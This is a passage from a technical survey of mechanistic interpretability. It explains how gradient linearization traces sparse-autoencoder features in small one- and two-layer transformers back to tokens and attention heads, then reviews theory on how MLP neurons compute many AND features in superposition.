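Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. The small models have plain ReLU, GELU or SoLU neurons. GPT-2 also has plain GELU neurons, so the weekday result is a better guide to GELU-1L, although GPT-2 Large has far more neurons. A model with a single layer of 512 or 2,048 neurons has to use them for every language and topic it covers, so it probably has more features per neuron.

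One could measure circuit size in GELU-1L more exactly than in Llama, because no later layers transform a neuron's output. With LayerNorm fixed, neuron i's contribution to the choice between "are" and "is" is exactly

(a_i − average of a_i) · (u_are − u_is) · w_i / s

where u_are and u_is are the rows of W_U for the two tokens, w_i is the neuron's output vector and s is the LayerNorm divisor. Adding these contributions from largest to smallest would show how many neurons the choice depends on, without training an SAE. The test would be informative only for predictions that the MLP contributes to substantially.

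## How is a given feature computed from the tokens?

An SAE shows when a feature fires, and the feature's logit weights show which tokens it promotes, but neither shows what makes it fire. If a feature depended on one neuron, a researcher could find out by reading that neuron's input weights. But most features in GELU-1L depend on hundreds of neurons, each of which computes a nonlinear function of its input.

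One way to trace a feature back to the tokens is linearization, which replaces the MLP with the linear function that best matches it near one input. In a two-week project in early 2024, a small team used this method on four features of GELU-1L and one of GELU-2L. They chose the features loosely and called the work preliminary, but they reported every feature they started on, so the five cases were not selected for success.

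### The gradient of a feature

Let e be the feature's encoder vector, with one coefficient for each neuron. Before the SAE applies its own bias and ReLU, the feature has the raw value

g(x) = Σ_i e_i φ(z_i), where z = W_in·LN(x) + b_in

Treat the LayerNorm divisor s as a constant, leave aside the subtraction of the mean, and write r_i for neuron i's row of W_in. The gradient of g with respect to the residual stream is then

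v = (1/s) · Σ_i e_i · φ′(z_i) · r_i

The vector v is the sum of all the neurons' input weights r_i, each multiplied by the neuron's importance for the feature, e_i, and by the slope of its activation function at the current input, φ′(z_i). A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, while GELU's slope changes gradually. The sum is a single direction in the residual stream, however many neurons the feature involves. Moving x a short way along v raises the feature's value faster than moving it in any other direction.

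This formula applies directly to the team's SAE for GELU-1L, which takes the neuron activations as input. Their SAEs for GELU-2L take the MLP's output instead, so e_i becomes the dot product of the encoder vector with neuron i's output vector.

For example, suppose a feature depends on two ReLU neurons. Let x1 be 1 when the current token is "is", and let x2 be 1 when the token before it is "it":

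neuron 1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

neuron 2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

g = 4 · neuron 1 + 2 · neuron 2

On "it is", both neurons have an activation of 0.5, so g is 3. Both have a slope of 1, so the gradient is 4·(1, 1) + 2·(1, 0) = (6, 4). Both tokens raise the feature, and "is" matters more. Other inputs give other gradients:

| Input | x1, x2 | g | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is" | 1, 1 | 3 | (6, 4) |
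| "is" without "it" | 1, 0 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| "it" without "is" | 0, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gradient on "it is" identifies the two tokens that matter but overstates their effects. Based on this gradient, removing "it" should lower g by 4, but the true change is 2 because neuron 1 switches off halfway through the removal. The gradient on "is" alone is more misleading, because it shows no effect for "it", although adding "it" would triple the feature's value.

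### From the gradient to tokens and heads

In a one-layer model, the MLP's input is the sum of the current token's embedding, information about position, and the output of the attention heads. The dot product with v is linear, so it splits into one term for each of these parts.

The embedding contributes v·E_t, where E_t is the column of W_E for token t. Computing this for all 48,262 tokens in GELU-1L's vocabulary shows which tokens should raise the feature most when they are the current token.

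A head contributes A_ij · v·W_O W_V x_j from each earlier position j. Dropping the attention weight A_ij and replacing x_j with E_t gives another list, which ranks tokens by how much they would raise the feature if the head attended to them. A researcher has to check separately whether the head does attend to them.

The approximation comes from work on activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes estimating this change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. Patching needs a new run for every component, but estimating the effects of all components takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for every head at every position of a 100-token text in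 GPT-2 XL. He recommends using the estimates to generate hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses with slower methods.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, studied the gradient as a feature direction. They started from the difference between two logits, such as those for "she" and "he", and propagated it backward through the model. The work on GELU-1L and GELU-2L starts from an SAE feature instead.

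### A code feature that also responds to Hindi

One feature in GELU-1L fires mainly on the token `('` in Python code, where it often opens a list of strings. The feature promotes "django", the name of a web framework, along with other tokens common in code.

The token with the highest embedding score is `('`, as expected, but the list also contains ह, a character used to write Hindi. The team ran the model on text containing ह and found that the feature responds to it, though less than to `('`. This response was not evident from the feature's strongest examples. The team measured the raw value, so the test does not show how often ह would activate the feature in ordinary text.

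Similar embeddings alone do not seem to explain why both tokens trigger the feature, since other tokens have embeddings closer to that of `('` and do not trigger it. It is unclear whether the model treats the two tokens alike for some purpose or whether this is interference.

Two attention heads supply the context. Head 0 responds to tokens that open strings and lists, and head 3 to closing brackets and to the spaces that begin a line of code. The attention weights need a separate check, because a single quotation mark scores high on head 0's list but contributed little in the team's example. From `('`, the attention score before the softmax was 51.15 for the quotation mark and 63.86 for the token `':`, so after the softmax `':` had about 330,000 times as much weight.

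Some of the listed tokens appear to be errors. The top token for head 3 was "Illustration", which had no apparent effect on the feature when the team put it into a few test texts.

### "It is"

Another feature fires on "is" after "it", and more strongly when punctuation comes before "it". The feature promotes "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended", which often follow "it is".

The current token accounts for half of the pattern. With LayerNorm held constant, "is" has the highest embedding score and "are" the second highest. Head 0 accounts for the other half, since the top three tokens on its list are forms of "it". The "keep … in" example required the same arrangement.

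To test the second-ranked token, the team gave the model ". It are". The feature's activation was only 0.15, compared with 1.90 for ". It is", so a token can rank high and still have little effect.

Head 1 was harder to interpret. Its top 20 tokens, including "stitial", "undes" and "consc", seemed unrelated to the feature, but two that the team tested did strengthen it:

| Text | Feature activation |
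|---|---|
| "then it is" | 1.39 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.52 |
| " undes it is" | 1.63 |
| ", it is" | 1.73 |

No natural text contains "stitial it is", so a search through examples would never have found this. The list also ranked the period only 9,097th for head 1, even though a period does occur before "It is" in natural text and raises the activation from 1.82 to 1.90.

### "Is" in theology and politics

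A third feature fires on "is", and sometimes on other forms of "to be", in texts about religion, philosophy or politics. It is a token-in-context feature, like the features for "the" in different fields. Its purpose isn't obvious from its logit weights, which favor a mixture of tokens such as "manifested", "violated" and "assertEquals".

How the feature arises is clearer. The embedding scores are highest for "is" and other forms of "to be". Head 0 attends to the current "is" and adds to its effect. Head 4 adds information about the subject matter. In the examples, it responded to "spirit", "Plato" and the "ism" of "fundamentalism", and the top tokens on its list include "mythology", "soul", "Divine" and "urrection".

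The team suggested that many token-in-context features may work this way, with the embedding supplying the token and a few heads collecting related words from the surrounding text. This is plausible because a head can easily attend to earlier words on a topic. But they traced only one such feature, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

### The contraction that seemed not to need attention

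The fourth feature fires on `'t` in words like "doesn't" and "won't", and more weakly on misspellings such as "dont". The team chose it because it seemed to fire on nearly every `'t`, whatever the context. The embedding scores are consistent with this, with `'t` ranked first and "wont", "didnt" and "not" also near the top.

In one example, linearization seemed to understate how much attention affected a feature. By that method, what the attention heads brought in from the text contributed a total of only 0.34 to the feature's value. Resample ablation, which replaces the attention output with the one from a text where the feature does not fire, changed the value by 1.12, more than three times as much.

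The team suggested that the ablation had captured nonlinear effects that the gradient misses. The worked example shows how this can happen, because a gradient taken where a neuron is off gives no weight to anything that could switch it on. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found the same problem in larger models, where gradient estimates of patching failed in two ways, both of which made important components look unimportant.

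However, the two numbers measure slightly different things. The 0.34 is measured against an attention output of zero, and it leaves out the start-of-text token and the layer's constant bias. The 1.12 is measured against a different attention output, which may itself have lowered the feature. A fairer linear estimate would multiply the gradient by the difference between the two attention outputs, as attribution patching does. If the result were still near 0.34, the nonlinearity would explain the gap. A result near 1.12 would mean that the gradient gives a good estimate and that the gap came from the first calculation's baseline and omitted terms. Either way, a small contribution in one example is not enough to rule attention out.

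### Where the linear approximation holds

The team used the `'t` feature to test how far a gradient from one text applies to others. They took the gradient on "The quick brown fox doesn't" and added it to the MLP's input on texts that ended in other words. They also computed the gradient separately on each text and compared it with the original:

| Last word | Raw value before | Increase after adding the gradient | Cosine similarity of the gradients |
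|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.89 | 0.77 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.41 | 0.79 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.36 | 0.84 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.05 | 0.91 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.11 | 0.96 |

The same change has twice as much effect on "dont" as on "testing". If the MLP were linear, the increase would be the same in every row and all the similarities would be 1. Adding the gradient raised the feature every time, so the gradient's general direction is useful even where its size is wrong.

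The feature in GELU-2L showed the same pattern more strongly. The team took 48 examples spread across the feature's range of raw values and compared their gradients in pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest values, 0.31 among the 24 with the lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. Similarity also rose fairly suddenly at about the point where the feature begins to fire. The SAE's ReLU cannot explain this rise, because the team left it out of the gradient.

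The team proposes that inputs that strongly activate a feature lie close together in activation space, where the MLP treats them alike. If so, averaging the gradient over many such inputs gives one direction that describes the feature fairly well. That direction would do little to explain why the feature is inactive on other inputs.

The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the size of the change. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP's output. Swapping one token for another is a large change. The model has only about 50,000 possible token embeddings and never receives one halfway between two tokens, so the gradient at one embedding may not predict the effect of swapping in another. Scores for whole tokens are therefore less trustworthy than scores for small contributions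 from a head.

### Why LayerNorm disturbs the gradient

So far s has been a constant, but it depends on x, so a more faithful gradient would also account for LayerNorm. Including LayerNorm made the gradients for the `'t` feature much less consistent. Their similarity to the gradient on "doesn't" fell from 0.77 to 0.32 for "testing" and from 0.96 to 0.82 for "dont".

LayerNorm divides by the vector's size, so the gradient can be zero even in the direction that a feature depends on. If x already points exactly along that direction, making x longer changes nothing, because LayerNorm scales it back.

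When x points only partly along the direction, the gradient loses only part of that direction. For example, suppose a feature's value is the first coordinate of x divided by the length of x. At x = (3, 1), which has length 3.16, the value is 3/3.16, or 0.95. If we hold the length constant, the gradient is (0.32, 0), which correctly shows that the first coordinate activates the feature. If we let the length vary, the gradient is (0.03, −0.09), which mainly shows that the second coordinate lowers the value and makes the first seem almost irrelevant.

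Dunefsky and Cohan had found no such problem in the cases they checked, where including or ignoring LayerNorm gave directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. They also proved that for a random feature direction, the expected angle between the two is small, at most about 5 degrees for a residual stream of width 512. But a random direction is almost at right angles to x, while a feature that detects the token in GELU-1L can point along a large part of x, because the residual stream holds little besides that token's embedding and one layer of attention output.

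The team recommended holding LayerNorm constant. Their own tests support this only in part. For each of the five features, they set the embedding or the attention output to zero, recorded the change in the feature, and checked how well the gradient had predicted it:

| Feature | Which gradient predicted the changes better? |
|---|---|
| `('` | Little difference |
| "it is" | LayerNorm included; holding it constant failed completely |
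| `'t` | LayerNorm included |
| "is" in theology and politics | LayerNorm constant |
| Python dictionary (GELU-2L) | LayerNorm constant, by a little |

The "it is" feature is the most puzzling, because holding LayerNorm constant gave it the more sensible list of tokens. One possible reason is that setting a large component to zero shrinks the residual stream, and LayerNorm then enlarges everything that remains. A gradient with s held constant does not account for this effect, so it may be better for identifying what a feature detects but worse for predicting the effect of removing a whole component.

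LayerNorm is only one source of error, and in larger models it may not be the main one. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with a linear function and briefly retrained them. Attribution patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small was no more accurate afterward, so the errors there probably come from other nonlinearities.

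Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from holding LayerNorm constant when estimating attention heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit. The error averaged 49% of the effects' typical size in the original GPT-2 Small and was zero in the model without LayerNorm.

### A dictionary feature in GELU-2L

In a two-layer model, a token can affect a feature in many more ways. The team studied a feature of the second MLP that fires on the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary, such as the last character of `{'name': '`. The feature most strongly promotes "Male" and "Female", which fit entries like `'gender': 'Male'`.

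Information can reach the second MLP directly from the embedding or through any combination of the first attention layer, the first MLP and the second attention layer. This gives eight routes, or 162 if each attention layer's eight heads are counted separately. For each route, the method carries the gradient backward through every component and computes a new gradient at each MLP.

The team looked closely at four routes:

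| Route to the second MLP | Tokens with the highest scores | Rank of an expected token |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, directly | "inex", "έ", "immer" | `'` is 159th |
| Current token, through the first MLP | `=”`, `':'`, `="` | `'` is 102nd |
| Earlier token, through head 2 of the first layer | `Î`, `)=\`, `))**(` | `:"` and `:'` are 4th and 5th |
| Earlier token, through head 2 and the first MLP | `':` | `':` is 1st |

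Head 2 has the clearest role. From the opening quotation mark, it attends strongly to the token just before, `':`, and its attention score drops steeply for earlier tokens. A quotation mark can open or close many kinds of string, so the token before it identifies a dictionary value. On strongly activating text, head 2 contributed more than any other first-layer head, both directly and through the first MLP.

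Some of the stranger tokens on head 2's lists have a real but weak effect, and others are listed in error. The normal sequence `': '` activated the feature at 4.54. Replacing `':` with `Î` gave no activation, but replacing it with `))**(` gave 1.04, and "perhaps", which ranked fourth on the route through the first MLP, gave 0.79.

The direct route from the current token was the least informative. To see whether one unusual example was the reason, the team averaged the gradient over the 100 strongest examples. The quotation mark rose from 159th to 87th, but the top of the list was still uninterpretable, with tokens such as "corro", "deton" and "VERY". Of the top 200 tokens, 119 had also been in the top 200 before averaging.

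They then changed the token on this route only, so that the second MLP received a different embedding while the rest of the model still received the quotation mark. Switching to "corro" raised the feature by 0.11. The gradient had correctly predicted the direction of this effect, but not its importance. Moving the embedding gradually toward "VERY" raised the feature at first, as the gradient predicted, but the effect then leveled off and reversed, so the prediction was wrong for the full move.

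The second MLP may make little use of the raw embedding. Nanda thinks that in GPT-2 Small the first MLP acts largely as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers read its output where we would expect them to read the token itself. If GELU-2L works similarly, we would learn little from the direct route. That would fit the table, where the current token's scores make more sense when computed through the first MLP.

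Estimates for routes through both MLPs may be less accurate still, because they multiply two approximations. In the worked example, the gradient predicted twice the true effect of removing "it". If a second MLP doubled the estimate again, it would be four times the true effect. The change in the first MLP's output could also switch neurons on or off in the second. The team expected these errors to accumulate, but none of their tests measured the combined error separately. In their overall check, the gradient predicted the effect of removing components fairly well across the 200 strongest examples, but much less accurately across 200 examples spread over the feature's whole range.

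### How many first-layer features feed one second-layer feature?

Two-layer models also make it possible to describe a feature in terms of earlier features instead of tokens. The team had a second SAE for the output of the first MLP. If feature i of that SAE has the decoder vector d_i, then

c_i = v·d_i

estimates how much one unit of it raises the dictionary feature. The team hoped that a handful of first-layer features would stand out. Instead, 512 of the 16,384 scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, which they took as a sign of dense connections.

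That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 370 of the scores would be that high by chance if they followed a bell curve. Some of the overlap with v must be accidental, as with the interference weights in the logits, because 16,384 decoder vectors share only 512 dimensions. The 512 high-scoring features could include a few real connections and hundreds of accidental ones.

The highest-scoring features were only partly informative. The top one fired on much the same text as the dictionary feature, a quotation mark after `':`, but it was often strong where the dictionary feature was weak, and vice versa. Another fired on `="`, which introduces a value in HTML, and a third on a token that displayed as gibberish.

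To check the scores, the team added each first-layer feature's decoder vector to the second MLP's input, one at a time, and measured the change in the dictionary feature. The scores predicted the changes very well on `{'name': '`, where the dictionary feature is strongly active, but not at all on `{'name': testing testing`, where it is inactive and the changes were smaller. So the scores describe the second MLP accurately in a context where the dictionary feature is strongly active. But the test added first-layer features whether or not they normally occur in that context, so it cannot show which ones the model relies on.

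For that, a score has to be multiplied by the first-layer feature's activation, which is zero for nearly all of them on any one token. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this sparsity to compute the connections cheaply. For SAEs on the input and output of a single MLP, the full table of gradients is

J = W_enc W_out · φ′(z) · W_in W_dec

where φ′(z) is a diagonal matrix of slopes, W_dec holds the decoder vectors of the input features and W_enc the encoder vectors of the output features. If k features are active on each side, only k² entries matter. With k = 32, that is 1,024 connections, compared with 268 million for two complete dictionaries of 16,384.

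A parallel project on GELU-2L in early 2024 shows that results can differ greatly when researchers count only active features. Its SAE decomposed the output of the second attention layer. That layer is linear once the attention weights are fixed, so the researchers could trace the SAE's features back to the layer's input without a gradient approximation.

One of their features fires in questions that begin with "Which". Several second-layer heads contribute, mostly by bringing information forward from the word "Which". At that word, the output of the first MLP mattered much more than that of the first attention layer. When the researchers patched the active first-MLP features one by one, a single feature that fires on the token "Which" stood out. This is the kind of sparse connection that researchers had hoped to find in the dictionary study, although this feature belongs to an attention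 layer and has a simpler function than the dictionary feature.

Another of their features predicts "board" when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. One second-layer head accounts for 94% of the variation in the feature's value. That head depends on head 2 of the first layer, which also identifies the `':` in a dictionary. Head 2 evidently passes on the previous token for several purposes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) later extended this work to models with up to two billion parameters.

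The density could also come partly from the SAEs. The team trained a separate SAE for each MLP, so one SAE may represent a property with a single feature while another splits it into ten, creating ten connections instead of one. The team suggested training SAEs on different layers together. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* later took this approach, adding a penalty on the entries of J so that training favors few connections as well as few active features.

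In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested how much the penalty helps in a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare. They removed connections between features, starting with the least important, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Across all four MLPs, the penalty improved the overall score by only 8.5%. It improved the score in the two middle layers but worsened it in the first and last.

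Fillingham and colleagues got a larger improvement, about 60%, by letting each SAE reuse the features of earlier ones. But that figure is relative to the number of possible connections, which reuse increases. Without that adjustment, the scores were better only in the first layer. Separate training probably adds some spurious connections, but these results aren't evidence that removing them would leave a simple diagram.

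### What the gradient cannot show

For inputs that strongly activate a feature, linearization shows which tokens and heads increase it, but not what the nonlinearity adds. On "it is", the two-neuron feature has a value of 3 and a gradient of (6, 4). A feature computed without an MLP, g = 6x1 + 4x2 − 7, has the same value and gradient on this input. But 2 of the two-neuron feature's 3 units arise only because both tokens are present (3 − 1 − 0 + 0), while the same calculation for g gives zero.

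The SAE makes the two even harder to tell apart because it applies its own ReLU to the raw value. A raw value of 6x1 + 4x2 − 7 therefore also produces a feature that fires only on "it is", and the conjunction would then come from the SAE, not the model. So the theological "is" feature shows that the token and the context both contribute, but not that the MLP computes anything from their combination.

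Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) raise a related objection to gradients in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A gradient might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one text, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames activate it on every text. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but hides what matters in any one of them. Dunefsky et al. therefore turned to transcoders, whose connections have a part that stays the same for every input.

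The gradient's variation between inputs is still informative, because a linear layer would have the same gradient everywhere. The gradients for strong and weak examples of the dictionary feature have a similarity of only 0.11, so the second MLP responds to changes very differently in the two cases. In the worked example, the slope for "it" is 4 when "is" is present and 0 when "is" is absent, and this difference comes from the conjunction. The gradient is also still a useful standard for judging other methods, as in Piotrowski's comparison of transcoders with MLPs.

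In a one-layer model, the approximation isn't necessary for the current token. With the attention output held fixed, computing a feature's exact value for every token in GELU-1L's vocabulary takes about 50 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Doing this twice, once with the attention output from a text containing "it" and once with the output from a text that doesn't contain it, would show how much of the feature depends on the combination for every token. Using the feature's values before the SAE's ReLU would keep the ReLU from affecting the result.

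## How can nonlinear neurons compute more features than there are neurons?

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features. If every conjunction needed its own neuron, GELU-1L could compute at most 2,048 of them across all the languages and topics in its training data. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, for a model with only 512 neurons, has more than 100 features for "the" alone. If the model computes such token-in-context features separately, they must share neurons. Theoretical work since 2024 has shown how features could share neurons and what the limits are.

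### Storing features is the easier problem

Even a single dimension can store two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this case to show how much the choice of readout matters. Suppose a model stores two nonnegative features, x1 and x2, in one coordinate as h = x1 − x2. ReLU(h) then recovers x1 and ReLU(−h) recovers x2, with errors only when both features are active. As the features get rarer, the share of their variance that these readouts miss goes to zero, whereas a linear readout always misses at least half.

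In many dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They still overlap a little. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a minimum for the interference when F features share d dimensions and every feature has a linear reading of 1 when it alone is active:

average squared interference ≥ (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

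For the three arrows 120 degrees apart, this gives ¼, which is the square of their −0.5 readings. For 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, the typical interference is at least 0.043. With infinitely many features it would be 0.044, so once features far outnumber dimensions, adding more hardly changes the average. Random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum. The 40 trained decoder matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined were 0.6% to 20% above it, so a theory that assumes random directions underestimates average interference only a little.

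The discussion so far covers only reading features that are already represented. The AND of two features is a new function, and computing it requires a nonlinearity, which an MLP layer applies only at its neurons.

### Reading 4,950 ANDs from 1,000 neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that shares neurons among all pairs of inputs. Take 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, which form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 neurons. Connect each input to each neuron with probability 0.1, always with a weight of 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1:

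neuron = ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1)

Each neuron is connected to about ten inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. A single neuron firing gives little information about which inputs are on, because ten inputs form 45 pairs. Averaging the neurons connected to both input i and input j gives an estimate of the AND of i and j. Each neuron has a 0.1 chance of being connected to any given input, so about 1% of the neurons, or roughly ten, are connected to both.

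Now suppose that exactly three inputs are on. If i and j are both on, each of the ten neurons outputs 1, or 2 if it also reads the third active input, for an average of 1.1. If only i is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless it also reads one of the other two active inputs, and the average is 0.2. If neither is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless it reads at least two of the three active inputs, and the average is 0.03.

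| Inputs i and j | Number of pairs | Average reading | The same without the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One on | 291 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither on | 4,656 | 0.03 | −0.7 |

Without the ReLU, the reading rises by 0.9 for each input that is on, so it only counts them. The ReLU turns the count into an AND by replacing −0.7 with nearly 0. Applying a threshold of 0.65 to the last column would also give the right answers, but then the threshold would be computing the AND, and this would take 4,950 threshold units. An SAE's own ReLU can mislead in the same way, by doing the computation itself.

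Averaging over ten neurons reduces the noise. When only one of the two inputs is on, a single neuron that receives both still outputs 1 or more 19% of the time. If each AND used only one such neuron, about 55 of the 291 pairs in the middle row would produce false ANDs. The average of ten neurons exceeds 0.65 in only about 0.2% of these cases, which leaves less than one false AND on a typical input.

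The random connections are uneven, however. About 50 pairs share three neurons or fewer, and there is roughly a one in five chance that some pair shares none. Someone building the layer by hand could redraw the random connections until every pair shared enough neurons.

### Why most inputs have to be off

With more active inputs, the averages move closer together and the noise grows:

| Active inputs | Both on | One on | Neither on | Noise in the "one on" reading |
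|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 0.41 |

When ten inputs are active, the readout for a pair with one input on is 0.9. This is not far below 1.1, the readout for a pair with both inputs on when three inputs are active. No fixed threshold works well for both three and ten active inputs.

The nonlinear part of the reading ("both on" − 2 × "one on" + "neither on") also shrinks. If p is the probability of a connection and k the number of active inputs, it is exactly

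(1 − p)^k

This is the probability that a neuron is connected to none of k given inputs. ReLU(sum − 1) differs from sum − 1 only when the sum is 0, so the ReLU affects only neurons whose inputs are all off. The probability is 0.73 with three active inputs and falls to 0.12 with 20, where the layer is almost linear.

### How many neurons the construction needs

Hänni and colleagues require every AND to have a linear readout that is within ε of the correct value whenever at most k of the m inputs are 1. They prove that, for a fixed k, the number of neurons only needs to grow as 1/ε² times a power of log m.

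The 1/ε² factor comes from a tradeoff between the error and the number of neurons for each pair. When one input of a pair is on, the average error is p(k − 1), so halving the error requires halving p. That leaves a quarter as many neurons for each pair, so keeping the original number for each pair takes four times as many neurons in total.

The number of inputs matters much less, because the chance that a pair shares no neuron falls exponentially as neurons are added. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about 10,000, but increasing the number of neurons from 1,000 to about 1,900 would be enough to keep the expected number of pairs that share no neuron the same.

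Results like this theorem describe how the required width grows with the number of inputs, so they don't give the number of features that fit into 512 neurons. The proof uses about log⁸ m / ε² neurons. With natural logarithms, log⁸ m is about 200,000 for 100 inputs, whereas one neuron per pair takes 4,950. Even before dividing by ε², the formula needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above around 10,000 inputs. However, nobody optimized the proof for small numbers, and the example above shows that much smaller layers can work.

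### Random weights also work

The weights don't have to be 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias also contains every pairwise AND. You can read the AND of i and j by adding up the activations of the neurons whose weights on i and j have the same sign and subtracting the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only i and j are on. Neurons whose weights on i and j have the same sign then output 0.80 on average, because the two weights reinforce each other, and the others output 0.33. If only i is on, the sign of the weight on j makes no difference, so both groups average 0.40 and cancel out. Each AND now uses every neuron in the layer instead of only ten.

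This may explain a puzzle Nanda raised about GELU-1L, where 92% of features did not rely on a small group of neurons. Hundreds of neurons could each carry a little evidence for a conjunction, with the rest of their activity averaging out. The subset construction fits his data less well, because an AND shared equally by ten neurons would be among the 4% of features that rely on about ten. The comparison is loose because Nanda measured decoder vectors, while the vectors discussed here are for reading a feature out.

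The result also weakens some evidence from probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. If a random layer contains every AND, finding one in a trained layer doesn't show that training put it there or that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues extend this warning to SAE features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small network trained on the all-pairs task, supports the warning with a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer stays frozen at random values.

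### When the inputs overlap

So far every input has had its own coordinate. In a transformer, the MLP reads from the residual stream, where features overlap. A neuron can still read a chosen set of features by using the sum of their directions as its input weights, but that sum also overlaps with all the other features. If the neuron reads q features in d dimensions and the directions are random, its weight on any other feature should be 0 but has a typical size of √(q/d).

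Suppose 10,000 features share 512 dimensions. A neuron that reads 10% of them has intended weights of 1 and unwanted weights of about 1.4, so the construction fails. A neuron that reads only ten features has unwanted weights of 0.14. But then only one neuron in a million reads both features in a given pair, so giving every pair ten shared neurons would take ten million neurons.

If the layer has as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, these two demands balance at around d^1.5 features, so m features need about m^(2/3) neurons. Hänni and colleagues give this width in their abstract, but their single-layer theorem gives a smaller one, √m/ε², both up to logarithmic factors. The estimate above supports the larger width for the subset construction.

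Random weights largely avoid the problem, because the readout accounts for the sign of whatever weight a neuron has on a feature, so no weight is unwanted. For inputs of roughly equal length, Hänni and colleagues prove that all the pairwise ANDs can be read from a random layer of width d with an error of about 1/√d, even if the number of features is a fixed power of d.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, have since worked out exact constants for a related problem. They store m features with random directions, activate k of them, and give each possible AND its own threshold unit. They don't limit the number of units, and calculate only how wide the stored vector must be. When k is large but m is vastly larger, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on the success criterion and the placement of the threshold.

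Their formulas for less extreme cases give larger numbers. With 16,384 features and 20 active, the vector needs about 2,800 dimensions for the best threshold to get all 134 million ANDs right with high probability. With the threshold halfway between one and two active inputs, it needs about 4,100 for the expected number of errors to approach zero. These are approximations for large k, but both are several times GELU-1L's width of 512. At that width, a model reading features this way would have to tolerate some errors or need far fewer ANDs.

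Part of the gap between the two figures comes from errors that occur together. One unusually high reading of a feature can cause an error in every AND that includes that feature. A few draws then contain many errors, which raises the average even if most draws have none.

### Choosing which ANDs to compute

A random layer contains every AND at once, each in a random direction. A trained layer has to compute the useful ANDs and write each in the direction that later layers or the unembedding read from. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, work out how many neurons and parameters this requires.

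Their lower bound comes from counting. Take m′ ANDs and m′ output positions. There are m′! ways to assign the ANDs to the positions, and each assignment needs different weights. For almost all assignments, the weights must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′. If the matrices are n by n and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then n must be at least about

√(m′ log m′)

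Conversely, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n chosen features, far fewer than the exponential number that n dimensions can store. This limit applies to any activation function, even if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, provided that share is under half.

The bound still allows far more ANDs than neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, W_in and W_out have a total of 131,072 weights. At 8 bits per weight, counting alone would allow about 71,000 ANDs in assigned positions, and the bound would be higher if the order of the outputs didn't matter. *Circuits in Superposition*, which proposes a way to compress many small networks into one large one, similarly concludes that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters.

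Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly meets their bound, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. The random-subset method relies on chance for two inputs to share neurons. This construction instead gives each AND a small random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of the AND's inputs there. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel fire only when both inputs are active, apart from accidental overlaps with other channels.

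For example, suppose 10,000 inputs form 5,000 ANDs, with each input used once, and each AND is assigned ten of 1,000 neurons. Each input then reaches 1% of the neurons instead of 10%. With three active inputs, the reading for an AND when only one of its two inputs is on falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Each neuron also receives only about 100 inputs, so if the inputs share 512 dimensions, the unwanted weights fall from 1.4 to 0.44.

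Output channels become crowded when one input takes part in many ANDs, so Adler and Shavit use them only for inputs with at most m′^(1/4) ANDs. When both inputs in a pair exceed this limit, the construction relies on chance overlap, as in the random-subset method. When only one does, it combines the two methods. The construction takes a fixed number of layers and makes no errors, but it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by about v · 2^v · log m. Since v · 2^v is 24 for three active inputs and about 21 million for 20, the construction shows what is possible only for extremely sparse features.

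### How errors grow from one layer to the next

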